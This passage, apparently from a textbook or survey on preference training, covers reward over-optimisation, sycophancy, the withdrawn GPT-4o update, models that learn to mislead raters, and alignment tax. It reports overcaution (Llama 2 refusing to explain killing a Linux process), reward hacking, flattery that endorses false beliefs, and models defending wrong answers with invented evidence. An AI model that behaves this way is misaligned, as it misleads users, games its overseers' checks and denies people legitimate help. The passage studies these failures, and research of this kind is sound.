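DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

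As β fell and divergence grew, the win rate rose and then dropped. Runs with a loose constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic curve in d fitted the win rates about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

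Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many different policies can fit the same labels. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two the same probability. One rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2, and another prefers answer 2 to answer 1. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of those two answers, so it is lowest whenever they are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does one that puts almost all its probability on answer 3, which no rater has judged, and splits the rest equally between the other two.

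Real datasets leave almost all possible answers unjudged. In a small artificial task with one labelled pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data and made the labelled ones less likely. For DPO and SLiC, the usual training statistics, loss and accuracy on preference pairs, were only weakly related to the quality of the summaries, so they are poor guides to when answers are getting worse.

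### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

A KL penalty discourages a model from giving answers that the reference model would be unlikely to give. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Some policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference model, and its answers may be no better than the reference model's.

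Suppose that the reference model produces an answer overrated by 1,000 points once in a billion times, and one overrated by a million points once in 10^18 times. A policy that gives the 1,000-point answer 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives the million-point answer once in 100,000 times also gains 10 points on average, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Larger errors can therefore be exploited with less divergence. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point gain would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

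The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In practice, a model would never produce an answer with a probability of one in 10^18 during training, so reinforcement learning could not reward it. Kwa and colleagues also think training will more often increase both the score and the divergence than settle on such a policy.

One study looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of divergence from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two models, although the search covered only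 a tiny part of the possible sequences.

If errors are light-tailed and also independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β keeps improving true quality, without limit if quality itself has none. That makes Gao and colleagues' decline puzzling. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the mediocre ones in between it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero. Even so, an answer with a score of 6 is almost certainly a mediocre one that got lucky, because a truly excellent answer of that quality is about a one-in-a-billion event. As the required score rises, average quality therefore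 approaches only one standard deviation above the mean, the top of the mediocre band, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at the starting average, but among mediocre answers the better ones still pass a high threshold more often.)

A different penalty may remedy the problem with heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's answers, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios dominate it. In the illustration above, the penalties for the two policies would be 11.5 and 18.4 nats instead of 0.15 and 0.0003, so exploiting a larger error would no longer bring a smaller penalty. Zhang and colleagues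 prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence restricts how far heavy-tailed errors can inflate the score. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did. The method doesn't address light-tailed errors that depend on quality.

### Can a model stand in for people?

Most of these measurements use a model in place of human raters. This may well affect where the curve peaks but not its general shape, since human labellers saw the same rise and fall in the summarisation experiment.

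*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared 7-billion-parameter models trained on crowdworkers' labels with models trained on labels from GPT-4 using a single prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). As optimisation continued, quality rose and then fell with human labels, but showed no fall with GPT-4's. With GPT-4's labels, best-of-1,024 also looked much better than reinforcement learning, which contradicted the human results.

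GPT-4 differed from the crowdworkers mainly in consistency, with a variability of 0.1 compared with their 0.35. The decline appeared when the researchers used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A simulated rater that matches people's average judgement can therefore still hide over-optimisation. Inconsistent labels are not the only cause, because Gao and colleagues' policies declined even though their gold model was perfectly consistent. Gao and colleagues' reward models were mostly much smaller, which may explain why the decline occurred despite the cleaner labels.

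A gold model also has faults. In the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given the sponge answer, so the experiment counted the result of the extra optimisation as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between what raters choose and what they want. Their curves measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold score, so any mistake in the gold score counts as quality. Human raters also reward answers that only look good or that flatter them. A larger reward model with more labels would learn those preferences more accurately, and training against it would produce such answers more reliably.

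## Which habits do human preferences exaggerate?

The best-studied habit is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic model agrees with a false claim, praises weak work because its author is asking, or abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Raters' preferences can also encourage habits such as writing at length.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose developers had all used human feedback. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user said they liked it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer from the user reduced accuracy by up to 27%. Newer models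 have replaced all five, but the researchers also looked for a cause in the preference labels, and that part of the study is less dated.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these features alone. It was right on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, although no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

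Flattery and accuracy conflict when a user believes something false. For 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues compared a flattering answer with a plain correction and with a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above the plain correction 95% of the time. Explained corrections usually scored higher than flattering answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder topics. The test was severe because each flattering answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a reward model, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

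Optimising against the same reward model had mixed effects. In one test, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but credited it to the wrong poet. The model repeated this error less often with best-of-n sampling, using up to 32 samples, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed.

Agreeing with the user is also sometimes correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three public datasets. The first is HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used. The second is Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on answers to their own questions. The third is Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more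 with the user minus the share in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers usually agreed with the user to the same degree. The preference for agreement is therefore weak overall, and much of it is justified. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters liked agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified agreement could teach a model that agreeing is rewarded in general.

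A weak preference can have a large effect. Excluding ties, people in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If agreement alone accounted for this in a reward model, agreeing answers would score about 0.35 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. At β = 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of agreement by 35.

### When training makes a habit more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition. They start from the formula for the optimum, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for all others. Then

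rate at the optimum − rate in the reference model = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

where the covariance is over the reference model's answers. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient.) A behaviour therefore grows exactly when, among the reference model's answers, it goes with a higher exp(r/β).

The proof starts with the rate at the optimum, which is the reference model's average of g × exp(r/β) divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the original rate leaves the average of the product minus the product of the averages, all divided by Z(x). The numerator is the covariance of g and exp(r/β) under the reference model.

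Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by the ratio of the average exp(r/β) over answers that show it to the average over answers that don't. Suppose every answer that agrees with a false claim scores two points more than every answer that corrects it. The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees, for a reference model that is unsure of the facts and for one that is confident.

| β | Reference model agrees 40% of the time | Reference model agrees 0.1% of the time |
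|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 5% |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 96% |

At β = 1, the odds rise 7.4-fold in both columns, but the confident model started out agreeing with the user so rarely that it still almost always corrects them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively removes the problem, although the lower rows show that this holds only while the penalty is strong enough. Real training offers some further protection because an answer this rare will seldom appear among the few sampled for each prompt. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model was already undecided.

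Weighting the reward more heavily, by lowering β, can even reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that all corrections score 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3, so a developer who tested the reward model by its average scores would expect sycophancy to fall. If the reference model agrees 40% of the time, the optimal model agrees 35% of the time at β = 2 but 79% at β = 0.5, because a small β gives most of the weight to the few highest scores.

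### From raters' choices to scores

If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose agreement. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time. For example, raters might pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. They would choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds would be about −0.09, so correcting answers would score slightly higher on average.

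Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. A rater may find the agreeable answer kinder without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture, but don't test, that in the second case the bias would be strongest when people judge answers to their own questions. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, although that dataset differs from the others in many ways.

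One study measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 generated answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The study then applied best-of-n to ordinary answers. A larger n made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and rarer on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned starting point.

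These results support the direction of the predicted change, but they don't establish its size in a commercial model. They also mean that the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on which prompts it uses and how far the policy can move on each.

### Can a correction to the reward prevent it?

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

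λ = β × log(average exp(r/β) of agreeing answers / average exp(r/β) of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, λ is zero. When all agreeing answers score two points higher, λ is two points, and the optimum again agrees 40% of the time. In the example with a few charming answers, λ is 0.86 points at β = 0.5, even though agreeing answers score lower on average. The researchers prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the corrected optimum has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected one, so it keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the feedback.

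The correction stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what the reference model already had. It also needs a detector that can identify false claims, and answers that endorse them, during training. People often imply their beliefs, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false claims. They did not train a model with either version. In earlier work they cite, subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

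An AI judge can replace human raters, but its instructions can reintroduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with each set of rules and with rules favouring the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the original rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rules and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

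### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert quotes an exchange in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this incredibly powerful. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

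OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

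A small change in weighting can be enough to reverse which answer training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the ratings count for half as much as the main reward, the honest answer leads by 0.25 points. If they count for 80% as much, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. At β = 0.05, training would multiply the odds in favour of the honest answer by about 150 in the first case, and the odds in favour of the flattering answer by about 55 in the second.

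OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial relied on users' approval, as did the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

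This is the clearest case of direct user feedback going wrong in a widely used product. The evidence about its cause is weaker, since OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of training with and without the new reward. OpenAI also noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect without further training when they placed a short profile of the user before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

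### Do models flatter before they see any preference labels?

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The first of their three tests measures how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure, and the second measures how often it agrees with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. The third covers personal advice and counts answers that validate users' feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

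| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
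| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the score rose by about 0.3 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning made a much larger difference, particularly to personal advice. The biggest later jump, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came after a further stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

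Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most came from supervised fine-tuning. They present this as suggestive evidence, since a dataset can activate the pattern without causing the behaviour.

The results are evidence against the idea that sycophancy enters mainly at the preference stage. They are weaker evidence about the influence of human raters. Tülu 3's developers, for example, had GPT-4o rate the answers in their preference data. Fine-tuning examples often come from existing assistants too, and recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output. If human feedback made early assistants sycophantic, later ones could have learned it by imitating them.

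Results for older base models are mixed. nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, found that two of OpenAI's base models sided with the user's stated opinion only about 53% to 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no leaning. Anthropic researchers had reported strong agreement in large models before RLHF, though those may not have been pure base models. The base models in the table sided with users' opinions about 72% of the time. The higher rate could reflect chatbot text in newer pretraining data, but the tests also differed in their topics and scoring.

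Part of the conflict disappears if sycophancy is more than one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how much more log-probability a model gave its own answer than a wrong one, and how much that lead fell when the prompt claimed the wrong answer was right. If the lead falls by 2, a model that started with a lead of 3 keeps its answer, while one that started with a lead of 1 changes it. Counting only changed answers would miss the claim's effect on the first model.

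By this measure, every base model gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. This makes sense for a model of internet text, in which professors are usually right about their subject. When asked only "Are you sure?", base models largely kept their answers, but every post-trained version changed its answer more often than its base model did, even when both had started out equally certain. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned answers they were confident in almost as readily as ones they were unsure of, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

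The base models that Yang and colleagues tested often dropped correct answers, but the rebuttals in that test escalated to detailed reasons and citations. Such rebuttals are more like the claims that swayed Yao and colleagues' base models than like an objection without reasons.

### Can post-training protect against sycophancy?

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to give similar answers across repeated attempts or rewordings, mostly using its own outputs as targets. The researchers first made models sycophantic, with examples in which users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training raised the rate of confirming wrong answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama 3.1 base models, but lowered it by 0.2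 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF is strongly protective, but their comparison can't isolate RLHF because the instruction-tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning. The rise in sycophancy in the base models didn't come from preference training, so the result doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theorem. In a separate test, Africa and Mani used a public reward model to choose training answers, which also increased sycophancy in their models. Post-training may make a model less vulnerable to one kind of later training while a biased reward still pushes it towards agreement.

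### Length, formatting and needless refusals

Raters can favour longer answers on any prompt, whereas sycophancy requires a user with an opinion. According to Lambert, over-optimisation typically produces wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful. Shapira and colleagues' theorem also applies to length, with the number of tokens in place of g. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.3. If lengths and scores are jointly normal, training lengthens the average answer by 30/β tokens, which is 30 tokens at β = 1 and 120 at β = 0.25.

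Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage because they contain more information. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues tried to separate length from quality in three RLHF settings. Most of the rise in reward came from longer answers, and a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement usually credited to RLHF. The judges that measured this improvement probably favoured longer answers too, so the finding casts doubt on the evaluation as much as on the training.

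Formatting influences votes far less than length does, according to *Does Style Matter?* (2024). The study added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses to rank models by visitors' votes. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A similar adjustment to a reward model could discourage padding, but it might also penalise answers that need to be long.

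Early assistants also refused too much. Lambert recalls that Llama 2's chat model would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process because it treated the request as one about harming a living being. He attributes such refusals mainly to developers' data guidelines rather than to RLHF itself. These refusals have become less common as developers have narrowed what they want models to refuse.

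### Wrong answers that look right

Persuasive errors are harder to spot than padding. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. RLHF made the models' answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

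The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to try. Nobody had asked for deception, but if a rater can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, both get the same reward, and the convincing one may be easier to learn. People with more time or better checking tools would probably have accepted fewer of the errors. But raters in commercial projects also work under time pressure, and this kind of training damages the judgements that the next round of labels depends on.

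### The goblin case

A reward can also spread a habit that nobody was thinking about. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed the increase while checking for verbal tics but was not alarmed.

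The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for the cause. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, called Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other ChatGPT responses.

The instruction explained some of the playfulness but not why mentions of the creatures were increasing. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, which scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As in Shapira and colleagues' theorem, training made the words more common because they went with a higher reward.

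OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as mentions of creatures increased in answers given with the instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without it, because the same parameters produce both.

Reusing the model's output could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful answer that happens to mention a goblin, and the model writes more answers like it. Some of those go into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next version more likely to produce them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. A KL penalty would do little to prevent this, because a reference model trained on such data would already have the habit.

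In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex.

The reward in this case was for a style, and OpenAI does not say that it came directly from human raters, so the case is evidence of how rewards spread habits rather than of what people prefer. The habit was also easy to search for, because it involved the word "goblin". Training could spread a slight tendency to flatter in the same way, but this would be harder to detect because no single word marks it.

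## Which abilities does preference training cost, and can the loss be avoided?

A chatbot uses the same parameters to answer politely, do arithmetic and translate French, so training that changes one of these abilities can damage the others. The loss of old abilities through new training is called catastrophic forgetting. When the new training aims to make a model behave as people prefer, the loss is called an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high alignment tax would encourage developers to keep using models that are more capable but less well behaved.

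### Is the ability lost or just not shown?

A lower test score doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. In DROP, one of the reading tests that Ouyang and colleagues used, one task is to read a passage about a city's residents and say which age group had the second most people. Answers are scored by F1, a measure of how many words they share with the expected answer, which here is "25 to 44". "The second largest group was 25 to 44" is also correct, but if every word counts equally it scores only 0.55 out of 1. A model that has learned to write full sentences for customers could therefore seem to read worse.

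A simple check is to put a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model what form the answer should take. Without examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 out of 100 on DROP, and the version after supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8. With four examples, they scored 35.3 and 35.9, so fine-tuning had hidden the ability without removing it. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 13.1 without examples and 27.8 with them, so the examples no longer closed the gap. That looks more like a real loss, although four examples may be too few to override a habit that reinforcement learning has strengthened.

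### Mixing in pretraining text

The table gives scores for the largest models with solved examples in the prompt, so it mostly leaves out losses of the first kind.

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
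| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF alone cut the translation score by a third, but it improved the model's judgement of whether a conclusion follows from a passage. The last column shows OpenAI's remedy, which adds a second term to the reinforcement learning objective:

γ × the average of log π(x) over pretraining text x

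The added term is the original pretraining objective, with a weight γ of 27.8. For every answer the policy wrote, training also used eight pieces of text from GPT-3's original data. Adding this term recovered most of the lost performance, and labellers liked the answers about as much as those from training without it. It also doubled the training time.

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF brought back some of the falsehoods that RLHF was supposed to train out, because pretraining text contains them. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true answers 31% of the time. RLHF alone raised this to 55%, but RLHF with pretraining text mixed in reached only 30%. The largest model kept most of its improvement, rising from 28% to 76% with RLHF alone and to 71% with the mixture.

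A stronger KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3 as the reference model. The reward fell sharply, and the reading scores still did not fully recover, probably because the penalty only covers the policy's answers to customers' prompts, whereas pretraining text covers almost everything. Even with pretraining text mixed in, the small model's reading scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below when they trained it for twice as long.

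Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained Anthropic's early assistants on human preferences, found that this training improved the abilities of larger models. But in InstructGPT, RLHF without pretraining text lowered scores on SQuADv2 at every model size. With examples in the prompt, scores fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The two projects used different data and tests, so a model's size is a poor guide to its alignment tax unless the training is also the same.

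Benchmarks can miss losses that matter to a business. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes two in a Chinese chatbot already in public use. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to give its name as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began producing invalid JSON, a structured format that other programs read. A missing bracket makes JSON unreadable to a program but hardly changes how good an answer looks, so a reward model may score the broken version almost as highly. The developers added a next-token objective on a small set of human-annotated answers to the affected tasks, much as OpenAI had done with pretraining text. They gave no figures for how well it worked.

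### Averaging the weights from before and after

Most developers who build on someone else's model don't have its pretraining text. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for remedies that don't need it. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations with ChatGPT, and then repeatedly on its own best-of-n answers.

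As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. A developer who tested only common sense early in training would have seen an improvement and missed the losses in translation and reading comprehension.

The researchers tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights (another name for the parameters), restricting training to a small set of added weights, and penalising changes in the model's predictions. All of these reduced the tax, and all of them reduced the reward. The best trade-off came from a method that needs no further training:

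new weights = (1 − α) × weights before RLHF + α × weights after RLHF

If a weight was 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 afterwards, an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.4. A developer can choose any point between the two models by varying α. For almost any given reward, the averaged model kept more of its old abilities than the alternatives did. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, although the mix included up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The researchers point out that this is still only about 0.01% of the original text.

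Averaging two networks could easily produce a useless one. Lin and colleagues suggest it works here because the two models still share many features, especially in the early layers, which handle basic properties of words. Averaging only the early layers improved both the reward and the old abilities, so they gave each part of the network its own α. This gave a better trade-off than a single α, and it also worked on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

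### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and likewise at other confidence levels. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.3.

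Pretraining encourages calibration because its penalty, −log p, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. A reward for correct answers doesn't encourage calibration in this way. Suppose that on many questions a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and that these probabilities are accurate. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always gives the likelier answer, it is right 70% of the time, so the reward pushes that answer's probability towards 100%. Accuracy rises by 12 points, but the model ends up giving a probability of nearly 100% to answers that are right 70% of the time.

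*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions and found that the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. Combining answers across several wordings did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good on each wording alone.

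Base models can be poorly calibrated even before further training. On mathematics problems, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it tested, nearly always from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers then made the overconfidence worse. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions evidently does not extend to long chains of reasoning, and reinforcement learning can harm calibration even without human raters.

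Human preferences can add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models often favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct. The conversational format also contributes. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

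Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words. For instruction-tuned models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that stated confidence is better calibrated than the probabilities but still tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people talk about uncertainty. Stated confidence can also be too low. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it began by saying there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knows.

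#### Repairing calibration

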